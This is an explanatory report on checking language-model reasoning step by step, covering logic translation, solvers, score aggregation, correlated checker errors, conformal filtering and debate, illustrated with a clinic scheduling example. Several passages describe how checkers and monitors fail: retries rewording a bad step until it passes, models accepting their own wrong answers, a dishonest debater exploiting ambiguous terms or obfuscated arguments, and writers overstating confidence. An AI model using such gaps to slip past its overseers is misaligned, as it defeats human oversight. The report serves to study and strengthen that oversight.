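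Feng and colleagues add that the method would have reported a contradiction if step 2 had wrongly put Charlie's age at 15 or less, but the formula they give wouldn't produce one. The premise only sets an upper limit of 18, and an age of 14 satisfies both limits. The solver would neither prove nor disprove the step, and the method would need another premise, such as a lower limit of 17, to show that it is false. The slip doesn't affect the paper's results, but it shows that readers can easily misjudge what a formula rules out.

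For the clinic's step 3 to follow, the method would have to find a missing premise. The weakest one that works is that fewer than 600 of the 1,000 appointments were early. If the clinic's records give the number of early appointments, they are the source for the premise. If they don't, the model might offer "most appointments are at 10:00 or later" as common sense, which is enough to make step 3 follow. A judge could easily accept this premise because it is true of many clinics, but it would be on a list where the manager can see it and look up the number.

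Step 5 would need a premise like "the clinic should adopt any opening hours that cut missed appointments by more than half", which few managers would agree to once they saw it written down.

### What a pass is worth

Feng and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. ProofWriter contains small artificial sets of facts and rules, BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA contains questions about US tax law. The column for chains that failed is calculated from the paper's other figures.

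| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers among those that passed | Correct answers among those that failed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% | 80.0% |

On ProofWriter, a pass is good evidence that the answer is correct. On BioASQ, the biomedical test, answers that pass are correct only about three percentage points more often than one would expect without the check. About 86 chains passed on the test's 340 questions, so the gain amounts to two or three answers, which could easily be chance. A failure is even weaker evidence of a wrong answer, since about four in five of the biomedical and legal chains that failed still had the correct answer.

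These figures measure only final answers. Without human verdicts on the steps, nobody can calculate how often the method rejected a sound step or accepted an unsound one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, from 2024, did the translating. Current models probably translate better, but that wouldn't necessarily make a pass more informative.

Nearly all the passes depended on premises that the language model supplied. When Feng and colleagues stopped the model from supplying premises, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. The quality of these premises matters a great deal, because any step follows if the model adds the step itself as a premise. In one of the tax examples, a step is that a section of the statute covers all agricultural labour. The model supplied the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour and labelled it common sense, although it is the legal point in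 question.

A judging model rated 87% to 96% of the premises taken from documents as grounded, and 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises as acceptable. The judge is also a language model, so these ratings are not an independent measurement.

Steps failed most often because they were ungrounded. In a ProofWriter example, the model needed only the fact that a mouse eats a tiger, but it added that nothing else eats anything. The text doesn't support this, since a rabbit also eats a dog. The extra claim didn't affect the answer. When the model received the error report, it dropped the claim and the chain passed.

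One round of such revision raised the pass rates on the three datasets to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, from 75.8% to 74.1%, from 81.4% to 82.0% and from 80.0% to 81.4%. The revisions therefore seem to have done more to make the reasoning easier to verify than to correct the answers. They also had little effect on the number of translation errors.

### Whether the valid steps reach the conclusion

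An answer can consist entirely of valid steps and still not prove its conclusion. Suppose the premises are that Ann is a nurse, that every nurse has a badge, and that everyone with a badge may enter the ward. The steps "Ann is a nurse" and "Ann has a badge" are both valid, but they don't prove that she may enter, because neither includes the rule about badges and the ward.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) use a language model to translate the premises, steps and conclusion together into logic. The theorem prover Vampire then tests whether each step is true, false or unknown given the original premises. VeriCoT instead tests steps against a growing list.

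Next, the method tries to build a complete proof path. It goes through the true steps in order and keeps each one that doesn't already follow from those it has kept. It then tests whether the kept steps entail the conclusion without the original premises. In the example about Ann, they don't, unless the answer also states the rule about badges. The test is informative only if no step repeats the conclusion, since every statement follows from itself.

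The method sorts correct answers into four groups by whether all the steps are valid and whether they form a complete path. It sorts wrong answers into two groups by whether any step is faulty. A correct answer with valid steps but no complete path may only need another sentence, while one with faulty steps and no complete path may have been a lucky guess.

To test the sorting, Zheng and colleagues took 200 problems with invented words such as "gorpus" and damaged three-quarters of the solutions by adding a false step, removing key steps, or both. The method correctly sorted all the solutions that were sound or had one kind of damage, and 96% of those with both. DeepSeek-R1, prompted to judge the solutions directly, correctly sorted between 82% and 96% of each of the four groups. But these errors were planted, and the sentences were so regular that they were easy to translate into logic.

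A harder test used reasoning by ten language models on FOLIO, a set of problems that people wrote in more natural English. Three of the researchers labelled the steps in a sample. The method's F1 score, averaged over the three verdicts, was 84, compared with 45 for GPT-4o and 38 for DeepSeek-R1 when they were prompted to act as judges. The judges often confused false steps with unsupported ones, which a solver separates by definition. However, the sample included only problems whose translations the prover could run, and both judges are now old models.

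### Designs from 2026

Several newer methods reduce the amount of translation or change who does it. Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues (2026), in *VeryTrace*, have a model rewrite the reasoning as steps of four types:

- A *compute* step contains a calculation, which a program repeats.
- An *assume* step takes something from the problem.
- A *deduce* step names its premises and a rule of inference, and a language model judges whether the claim follows.
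- A *conclude* step gives the answer.

A program also checks that no step relies on a later one. The rewriting model couldn't treat the clinic's step 3 as a calculation, because a calculation may use only known values and *N* is unknown. If it treated step 3 as a deduction, the verdict would again depend on a model's judgment.

How much a program can check depends on the subject. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a program handled 81% of the checks on calculations. On CLUTRR, a set of short stories about family relationships, it handled under 3%. With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking in every role, VeryTrace raised accuracy on AIME from 83% to 90%, a gain of only two problems out of 30. It raised accuracy on CLUTRR from 36% to 70%, but having the model just write and answer its own checking questions did equally well. When used to check school arithmetic in ProcessBench, VeryTrace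 accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of sound ones.

Zhong and colleagues also try to keep the translation from hiding the writer's mistakes. One model call extracts the facts and constraints from the problem alone, so it can't leave out a constraint to fit the reasoning. But the next call, which is given the reasoning, has instructions to add any further assumptions it finds there. An assumption the writer invented can still get in this way, and a language model has to catch it later.

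VeriCoT and VeryTrace check a finished answer. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step as soon as the model has written it, before it can affect the rest. The model states the context that the step uses, any unstated background knowledge (such as "a father is a parent"), and the conclusion. The step then gets a score:

score = *λ* × fidelity + (1 − *λ*) × verification.

Fidelity is 1 if the context comes from the problem, the background knowledge is acceptable and the statements are consistent, and 0 otherwise. Verification is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the solver refutes it, and a value in between if the solver can't decide. The step's score combines the two, with weights set by *λ*. If this score or the running average is too low, the model gets a short error report and rewrites the step.

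Partial credit is meant for steps that are too hard for the solver, but open steps such as the clinic's step 3 seem to get it too. With *λ* at 0.5 and half credit, an open step with acceptable premises would score 0.75, so only a higher threshold would reject it.

Checking during generation raised GPT-4o mini's average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 70.7% to 78.5%. But on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 62% to 55% even though the share of steps that the solver couldn't verify fell from 46% to 16%. Hu and colleagues use the same kind of solver check to steer the rewriting and to measure the result, so the method partly selects for a rise in verified steps. In *interwhen*, Bhat, Chanda and colleagues also check work during generation, but mainly on tasks such as mazes and puzzles, whose rules already amount to a specification.

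The model that writes the reasoning can also write the formulas. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do this with a method called PRoSFI. Alongside its ordinary reasoning, the model records each step's conclusion as a formula, with the rule it used and the few earlier statements it depends on. A prover then tests whether the conclusion follows. This is much easier for a small model than writing full proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. When the researchers tried Lean proofs instead, only 14% of the outputs on hard problems had both a correct answer and proofs that Lean accepted.

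The model earned the full reward only if its answer was correct and every step passed. After training, it answered 93% of the hard problems correctly, and in 76% its reasoning was also sound. A model trained only on final answers was correct in 91% of cases, but its reasoning was sound in only 22%. The language model gpt-oss-120b judged whether the reasoning was sound.

These results come from artificial logic problems whose premises were already in formal language, so they avoid much of the translation a clinic report would need. Chen and colleagues also point out that passing every check doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, because the formulas may not cover everything in the text.

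Even with a correct translation, a prover may fail to find a proof. *ProofGap* (Xie, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured this separately from translation, using textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis. The solutions were split into 26,116 small obligations, each of which is to prove one statement from those available at that point. An automatic solver proved 10.9% of them, and an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol brought the total to 29.6%. Every obligation also has a Lean version with a verified proof, so the remaining 70% were presumably provable.

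Those percentages are for a lightweight checker with 18 commands, and proving that *N* must be below 600 is far easier than most proofs in analysis. Still, they show why a supervisor should distinguish "the prover found no proof" from "the solver found a counterexample". Only a counterexample shows that the step doesn't follow from the statements as translated.

### Whether the translation keeps the meaning

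The main objection to all these methods is that no formal proof shows that a formula means the same as its source sentence. Feng and colleagues accept this. Their method can prove that the translated steps follow from the translated premises, but it can't guarantee that the original reasoning or the premises are correct. Checking a step this way still requires a judgment that nobody has formally specified, now about the translation and the premises instead of the step itself.

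One of the paper's examples shows what can go wrong. The question was whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, could deliver drugs. A document stated that they let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass. The model's answer relied on them letting through macromolecules, which are heavier, and the solver correctly found a contradiction. The model then revised its answer to say that one type of hemichannel lets macromolecules through, and the paper reports that this version passed.

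But the conflict is still there. The formulas printed for the revised answer can all be true only if there are no macromolecules. The translation left out the obvious fact that macromolecules exist, so the solver misses a contradiction that any biologist would see.

Translation also handles hedged statements badly. Step 4 of a tax example included the remark that there "might be jurisdictional implications", which VeriCoT couldn't express as a formula. The model deleted the remark, and the chain passed. Zheng and colleagues remove hedged statements in advance by searching for words like "possible". Removing them does little harm in logic puzzles, but hedges can be essential in advice. "Some patients may not be able to come after 10:00" is one of the most useful things the clinic's manager could read, and a supervisor who rewards passing chains would teach the writer to leave it out.

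The best measurement of translation accuracy among these papers also comes from Zheng and colleagues, who used GPT-4o as the translator. On ProofWriter, almost every translation was correct. On FOLIO, the prover could run 96% of the translations, and 88% of the individual premises were logically equivalent to formulas written by people, but the prover's result for the conclusion matched the known answer in only 71% of the problems. One wrong premise can spoil a proof, and if each of five premises has an independent 88% chance of being right, all five are right only about 53% of the time. The system could also retry a translation when its result disagreed with the known answer, which the clinic can't do.

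Other evidence that a translation is faithful is weaker. Zhong and colleagues had a language model rate the faithfulness of 400 translations of planning problems from 1 to 10. The average rating was 7.72 when the checker's verdict was right and 7.55 when it was wrong, so the rating would hardly help a supervisor spot a bad verdict. Xie and colleagues had several language models review the Lean translations and sent a person every case that any of them flagged. This is sensible for a benchmark but takes a lot of work for a single report.

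Translation has the advantage of bringing out premises that are shorter and easier to inspect than the original argument. Feng and colleagues argue that users then only have to judge the premises, not find them. It is much quicker for the manager to look up whether fewer than 600 appointments were early than to work out what is wrong with step 3. However, the manager would still miss a false premise that they also believe.

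The defence works less well when the translator gets the step itself wrong. Suppose it writes step 3 as a comparison of counts, 108 > 72. The solver can prove this from steps 1 and 2 alone, so the list gives the manager no missing premise to inspect, and the method misses the mistake it was supposed to catch.

A supervisor can reduce this risk by having two models translate the step independently with the same set of terms, then using the solver to test whether each formula entails the other. The formulas 108 > 72 and 108/*N* > 72/(1,000 − *N*) would fail this test because only the second depends on *N*. The test can't catch a mistake that both models make, so it is still worth putting each formula that the recommendation depends on back into plain words for a person to read. The reader would easily see that "108 is more than 72" doesn't compare rates.

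## Combining step verdicts into a decision

A checker returns a verdict or score for every step, but the clinic's manager has to make one decision about the whole answer. The supervising layer needs a rule for combining these results and an estimate of how often the checker is wrong, because even a low error rate per step adds up over a long report.

### Four ways to combine scores

Suppose an argument has five steps, its conclusion needs all of them, and a checker scores the third at 0.10 and the others at 0.95. The supervising layer could combine the scores by taking their minimum, product, arithmetic mean, or geometric mean (the fifth root of the product). The table compares this argument with two that have no bad step.

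| Argument | Minimum | Product | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps, one at 0.10 and four at 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Five steps, all at 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Fifty steps, all at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The arithmetic mean ranks the broken argument above the one whose steps are all fairly plausible, which is why Shukla and colleagues object to it. Their Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score (RAFS) has four parts: whether the steps are valid, whether they support the answer, how often repeated attempts reach the same answer, and how similar the reasoning in those attempts is. They consider every part necessary, so high scores on some parts must not make up for a failure on another. If one part scores 0 and the others 0.9, the arithmetic mean is about 0.68, while the minimum and the geometric mean are 0. They choose the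 geometric mean because the minimum lets a single badly calibrated part decide the result.

But checkers rarely give a score of exactly 0. If the failed part scores 0.10, the geometric mean is 0.52, which would pass a threshold of 0.5. The geometric mean also hides a bad step in a long text. If one step in a 50-step argument scores 0.10 and the rest score 0.95, the bad step lowers the mean only from 0.95 to 0.91. RAFS combines step scores with a weighted mix of the geometric mean and the minimum, which with equal weights gives the broken argument 0.35. The RAFS paper presents a framework for mathematical reasoning and doesn't yet report the results of its confirmatory study, so its case for these rules is theoretical.

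The product of the step scores has the clearest meaning when each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the chain rule of probability to show that the product is then the probability that the whole argument is correct. Some process reward models instead estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Multiplying those estimates makes no sense, because five estimates of 80% would give 33%, even though each one puts the chance of success at 80%. For such models, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) recommends using only the last score.

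The product also falls with every added step, so it favours short texts. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) tested this effect when a program picks the best of 32 solutions to a mathematics problem. The test replaced one candidate with a copy of another, with one step deleted from the copy, and checked whether the pick changed. Across seven scoring models and two sets of problems, the pick changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 comparisons, by an average of 9.6 percentage points, although three of the differences were not statistically significant. The accuracy of the final answers barely differed between the two rules. With one of the scoring models, they picked different solutions for 216 of 500 competition problems, but the product's picks had the right answer for 372 of the 500 and the geometric mean's for 369.

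The best rule for picking among solutions may not be the best for rejecting unsound ones. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) found that the arithmetic mean of the step scores was slightly better than the minimum for picking solutions, but still used the minimum because one error invalidates a proof. This reasoning also applies to a recommendation, as long as the rule covers only the steps that the conclusion depends on. If a report gives two independent arguments for opening later, a fault in one doesn't affect the other. The supervising layer can use the recorded links to find the steps that each conclusion needs, then take the minimum over those.

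### How errors add up over a long report

Rejecting a report when any necessary step fails is the minimum rule with a threshold. Its weakness is that every sound step is another opportunity for a false alarm. If the checker wrongly rejects a sound step with probability *f*, the chance that it flags a sound report of *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose a checker wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, and a report is flagged if any of its steps is flagged. If the errors are independent, the checker would flag 1 − 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or 45%, of sound reports with 30 steps.

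Suppose a supervisor has 1,000 reports of 20 steps each, and 100 of them contain one bad link. The checker catches 80% of bad links and has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reports | 164 | 736 | 900 |
| Reports with a bad link | 83 | 17 | 100 |
| All reports | 247 | 753 | 1,000 |

Only a third of the flagged reports are bad. About 17 of the accepted reports, or about 2%, are also bad. In three or four of the flagged bad reports, the checker missed the bad step and flagged a sound one instead, so the writer would be told about the wrong step.

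These proportions depend heavily on how common bad reports are. If 10 of the 1,000 reports had a bad link, the same checker would flag about 189 reports, only eight of them bad. The supervisor can limit the work by having a person read the flagged steps and what they rely on, instead of whole reports. In the original example, the checker flags about 279 of the 20,000 steps.

All of this assumes that the checker's mistakes on different steps are independent. In practice they may cluster. For example, a checker that misunderstands an abbreviation could reject every step that uses it. Clustering puts the same number of false alarms into fewer reports. At the extreme, if the checker rejected either every step of a sound 30-step report or none, a false-alarm rate of 2% per step would affect 2% of such reports instead of 45%.

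### Retries

A common response to a rejection is to send the work back for another attempt, which helps when the rejection was a false alarm. The checker in the example accepts a sound 20-step report 82% of the time on the first attempt and 97% of the time within two independent attempts.

Retries give a writer that keeps making the same mistake more chances to get it past the checker. If the checker misses a bad step 20% of the time, the chance that the step gets through within *k* independent tries is 1 − 0.8<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 36% for two tries and 67% for five. Even with a miss rate of 5%, it is 23% for five tries. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since rewording a sentence is enough to produce a new verdict.

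The supervising layer should therefore limit the number of retries and keep every verdict, not just the last. Four rejections followed by one acceptance are strong evidence against a link when only its wording has changed. An acceptance means more if the writer has added what was missing, such as the number of early appointments.

### When a second checker adds little

Adding a second checker and rejecting a step when either objects should reduce misses. If each misses 20% of bad links and their misses are independent, both miss only 4%. If they always miss the same links, both still miss 20%, so the second adds nothing. For two checkers with the same miss rate *m*, the probability that both miss is

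*m*<sup>2</sup> + *ρm*(1 − *m*),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%. The second checker also adds its own false alarms. Two independent checkers that each have a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 33% of sound 20-step reports, up from 18%.

Recent measurements suggest that language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models regardless of company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines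 AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on natural language inference, which is close to checking a link. For judges whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent judges that would give equally precise results is roughly

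*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges (9/4.1). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Answers were scored against the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the 51 items may be ambiguous sentences rather than real errors. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. A majority vote reached 72.0% accuracy, about the same as the best single judge's 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the vote.

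In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that newer models share even more of their errors. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. On one dataset the models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Choosing between answers is a different task from checking steps, so the exact figures may not carry over.

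Models' errors are also correlated in specialised work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For labelling products in online shops, *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so mixing families reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it.

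Models also seem to be particularly bad at checking their own work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave models wrong answers to questions about medical images without saying which model had produced them. After allowing for each model's general leniency, the researchers found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

Using a different model as a checker may help, but it is hard to tell whether the gain comes from the model being different or simply better at checking. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by a model logged as Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%, but this was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A smaller model from another developer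 did no better than the original model. Song is the only author and could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews, so the result needs repeating.

Giving the second checker different evidence may matter as much as changing the model. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several reasons a model can find its own errors, including a narrower task and a fresh look at a source. In the clinic example, using a program to count the early appointments in the records avoids confusing the two percentages.

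### Filtering claims with a statistical guarantee

The rules so far don't specify where a supervisor should set the threshold. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets it from labelled examples so that the error rate on new examples stays below a chosen level. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to remove doubtful claims from an answer.

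Removing claims one by one can leave others without support. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026), which builds on their work, gives an example from the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The claim that *p*<sup>2</sup> is even makes sense only if the answer keeps the earlier claim that *p*<sup>2</sup> = 2*q*<sup>2</sup>. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore call an answer coherently factual only if a reader can deduce every claim from the earlier ones, the question and accepted knowledge. Their method works as follows:

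1. A language model splits an answer into claims and draws a graph with arrows from each claim to those that depend on it.
2. Each claim gets a risk score. In the simplest version, a model answers the question five more times, and a claim that rarely reappears gets a high score.
3. For any threshold, a program keeps the claims whose risk is low enough, then removes every claim that depends on a removed one.
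4. People label a set of answers, which shows how high the threshold can go for each answer before the kept part includes a bad claim.
5. The program chooses a threshold that is strict enough for nearly all the labelled answers, and applies it to new ones.

If the supervisor accepts an error rate of *α* and has *n* labelled answers, the threshold must leave at least (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) of them, rounded up, coherently factual after filtering. With 50 answers and an error rate of 10%, that is 46, and a new filtered answer then has at least a 90% probability of being coherently factual. On competition mathematics, the method reached 90% while keeping close to 80% of the claims.

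The guarantee assumes that the new question and the labelled ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Forty labelled reports on opening hours would therefore give no guarantee about a report on hiring. The guarantee is also an average over questions, so the method could be right more than 90% of the time on easy ones and much less often on hard ones. It also depends on what the annotators regard as deducible, which the researchers admit is subjective.

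An answer can also meet the guarantee without being useful. The definition doesn't require claims to be relevant, and an empty answer contains no errors. At an error rate of 10%, only 64% of the error-free mathematics answers still contained a correct final answer. If the method removed step 3 of the clinic's answer, it would also have to remove steps 4 and 5, which would leave the manager with two counts and no recommendation.

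The graph is another weak point for prose. GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long answers. Its graphs for biographies were nonsensical and contained loops, because most facts about a person's life don't depend on each other. Business reports probably fall between proofs and biographies in how much their claims depend on each other.

### Testing a run after every step

Conformal filtering works on finished answers, but a supervisor may want to stop a failing agent early. Checking the agent's score after every step brings back the problem of accumulating false alarms. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) solves this by limiting the false-alarm rate for the whole run.

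The method uses past runs with known results and a verifier's score for each step. After each step of a new run, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. Suppose 60% of past runs succeeded, and a simple statistical model trained on them gives the new run an 80% chance of failing. The scores are then (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one.

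The method finds the highest ratio in each successful past run and sets the threshold so that few of these maximums exceed it. Because each maximum covers a whole run, the supervisor can check the ratio after every step without raising the false-alarm rate above the limit.

Because the threshold is set from a limited sample, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the method flags at most a share *α* of successful runs. Setting the threshold takes at least log *δ* / log(1 − *α*) successful runs, which is 59 if *α* and *δ* are both 5%, and estimating the ratio takes separate runs. In the experiments, a few hundred labelled runs were enough for good results.

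With the false-alarm limit set at 40% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, E-valuator caught 78% of failing runs and flagged 31% of successful ones. The verifier's raw scores caught 84% of failing runs but flagged 60% of successful ones, well over the limit. A method that stays within its limit can therefore still raise many false alarms if the underlying scores are poor and the supervisor wants to catch most failures.

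The standard version limits false alarms but not misses. A supervisor who worries more about bad advice can set the threshold from failing runs instead, which limits misses. Either guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the old ones. A run counts as successful if its final result is correct, even if one of its steps was unsound. For the clinic, an expert would have to label past reports as good or bad, and the guarantee would then be about agreement with that expert.

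### Measuring a checker with planted errors

All of these calculations need error rates. A test on 40 past analyses that an experienced colleague has marked gives only rough ones, and planting errors is the quickest way to add examples with a known fault:

1. Start with marked reports from the writer that the clinic will use.
2. Copy some of the sound reports and plant one error in each copy. Record its type and position.
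3. Mix the copies with unchanged reports and with reports in which the colleague found real errors.
4. Run the checker and count its misses for each type of error, as well as its false alarms.
5. Set the thresholds on one half of the reports and measure the error rates on the other.

The planted errors should include omissions. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared omissions, contradictions and invented facts in reasoning, and found that omissions were the hardest for both people and models to detect. To plant one of each in the clinic's reports, the supervisor could delete the number of early appointments from a sound comparison, change 108 to 180, and add a survey that never took place. An average over all three types could hide that the checker misses most omissions.

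Measuring a checker's miss rate requires real errors as well as planted ones, which are often easier to find. The miss rate also depends on which model wrote the answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 checkers on answers from 15 models and found that weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easy to catch. Stronger models carry an early mistake through consistently, and checkers accept the result more often. A miss rate measured on an older model's reports may therefore understate how often the checker will miss errors in its successor's reports.

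If the checker catches 80 of 100 planted errors, its true detection rate for such errors is plausibly between 71% and 87%. If it catches all 59 of 59, the supervisor can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such errors. Once the checker is in use, an expert should keep reading a random sample of accepted reports, since misses never appear among the flagged ones.

### Accept, redo, ask a person or abstain

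RAFS uses two thresholds. It accepts work that scores above the higher one if the uncertainty is low, sends work that scores below the lower one for review or another attempt, and otherwise gives no verdict. A single score doesn't show what would fix the problem, so the supervising layer should also use the reason for the verdict.

| Decision | When it makes sense | Example from the clinic |
|---|---|---|
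| Accept | Every step that the conclusion needs has passed, and the measured miss rate is tolerable | The counts match the records and the comparison uses rates |
| Redo | The verdict names a fault that the writer can fix, and it has retries left | Step 3 needs the number of early appointments, which is in the records |
| Ask a person | The question is about values, the checkers disagree, or the retries have run out | Whether fewer missed appointments are worth losing the early hours |
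| Abstain | The evidence doesn't exist or nobody can obtain it in time | The clinic never recorded the times of its appointments |

To redo a piece of work, RAFS keeps the steps before the first suspect step and has the writer replace the rest. This saves effort and makes the change easier to inspect, but it is safe only if the checker hasn't missed an earlier error.

Whether a person should review accepted work depends on the costs. In the example with 1,000 reports, about 2.2% of the accepted ones had a bad link. If acting on a bad report costs the clinic $5,000, each accepted report carries an expected loss of about $110. A $60 review that catches every bad link would be worth paying for. A review that catches half of them would save only about $55, less than its price, and the clinic would do better to spend the money on an improved checker or more evidence.

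## Errors that checking each step does not reveal

Suppose the writer has repaired its answer to the clinic's manager. The records show 500 early appointments, so patients missed 108 of 500 early appointments (21.6%) and 72 of 500 later ones (14.4%). If the early patients moved to later times and missed appointments at the later rate, the total missed would fall from 180 to 144. The manager had already said that a cut of this size would be worth losing the early hours. The checker correctly accepts every step, but the recommendation can still be wrong.

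### What can be wrong when every link is sound

A premise can be false even if the writer copied it correctly from its source. Suppose the receptionist records patients as missing after five minutes, and there is often a queue at the desk before 10:00. If 36 of the 108 early patients recorded as missing did see a doctor, the true early rate is 72 of 500, the same as the later one, and no longer supports opening later. A checker that compares the text with the log can't detect this. The manager could compare a random sample of the 108 entries with the doctors' own notes. Checking ten would take perhaps half an hour. If a third of the entries are wrong, that sample would reveal at least one mistake about 99% of the time, but rarer errors would need a larger sample.

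The log could also be accurate but incomplete. Suppose the software deletes an appointment when the patient cancels, even an hour beforehand, when nobody else can take the slot. If patients cancelled 10 early appointments and 90 later ones at such short notice, the doctors had nobody to see in 118 of 510 early slots (23%) and 162 of 590 later ones (27%). Moving patients to later hours would then probably waste more of the doctors' time.

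No step contains this error, so the manager has to look outside the text. The manager can ask whoever runs the log what it leaves out, which takes a few minutes. For a more thorough check, the manager can have someone who hasn't read the answer write down the facts that would reverse it, then look up each one. Even after the manager confirms the omissions a reviewer finds, nobody can confirm that nothing else is missing, so it makes sense to set aside a fixed amount of time for the search.

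A word can change meaning between steps. Suppose a model writes that 80% of patients in a survey don't need early appointments, and concludes that few of them need appointments before 10:00. If the survey defined "early" as before 8:30, the conclusion doesn't follow, although the wording suggests that it does. Translating the steps into logic won't expose the error if the translator uses one symbol for both meanings.

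Barnes and Christiano reported the same problem in *Debate update* (2020), from experiments where people argued for opposing answers in front of a judge. A dishonest debater could make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning was convenient. For debates between language models, they proposed saving a copy of the model when it makes a statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which has no information about which part of the argument was later disputed. A supervisor can do something similar by giving a fresh session the text up to the first use of "early" and asking what the word covers. Someone has to choose the important words, and each one needs a separate request.

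A conclusion can be doubtful even when each step toward it is likely to be right. Suppose a forecast depends on ten steps, each 95% likely to hold if the earlier ones do. A reader might reasonably accept each one, but the chance that all ten hold is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. For 90% confidence in the forecast, each step would have to be about 99% certain. The supervising layer can catch this error by requiring a probability for each step, multiplying them, and comparing the product with the confidence required for the decision.

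As with step scores, multiplying the probabilities works only if each one takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose "the early patients will accept later times" and "later appointments will not become harder to book" each have a 50% chance of being true, but if one is true the other is false. Multiplying gives a 25% chance that both are true, when the correct figure is zero. Barnes and Christiano therefore require debaters to state each probability assuming the earlier answers are correct.

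The main difficulty with this check is getting honest probabilities. If a statement has a 98% chance of being true, a writer that claims 99.99% will look better than an honest one 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano remove this advantage with a proper scoring rule, under which stating the real probability gives the best average score. For example, the penalty could be −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the writer gave to the actual outcome. The penalty for the exaggerated claim is then almost zero when the statement is true and 9.2 when it is false, an average of about 0.18. The penalty for the honest claim is 0.02 when the statement is true and 3.9 when it is false, an average of about 0.10. The clinic could use such a rule only for statements whose truth it eventually learns.

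An argument can also be sound but answer a different question from the one asked. The manager asked how to reduce missed appointments, and the writer showed that one measure would reduce them. The writer never considered whether text reminders would work better and let the clinic keep its early hours. The test for a complete proof path doesn't detect this, because the steps reach the stated conclusion.

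Barnes and Christiano describe a similar problem in debates, where true claims can together suggest something false. The honest debater couldn't object, because the rules only allowed disputes about single claims. The researchers therefore added a question to each round about which answer is better, given everything both sides have claimed. Similarly, a supervisor can ask a checker whether the steps, if all true, answer the manager's question. This takes only one request, but the checker has to judge the whole answer, which is the difficult task that step checking was meant to avoid.

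### Arguments in which nobody can find the fault

All these checks assume that someone who looks in the right place will recognise the error. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often avoid being caught by using an argument so large that neither side knows which part is wrong. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They discovered it while testing debate as a way to supervise models that know more than their judges. The debaters split a disputed claim into smaller ones, pick one to argue about, and repeat this until the judge can decide a claim directly. In the experiments, people debated physics problems. The researchers chose judges who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the problems would be difficult for them.

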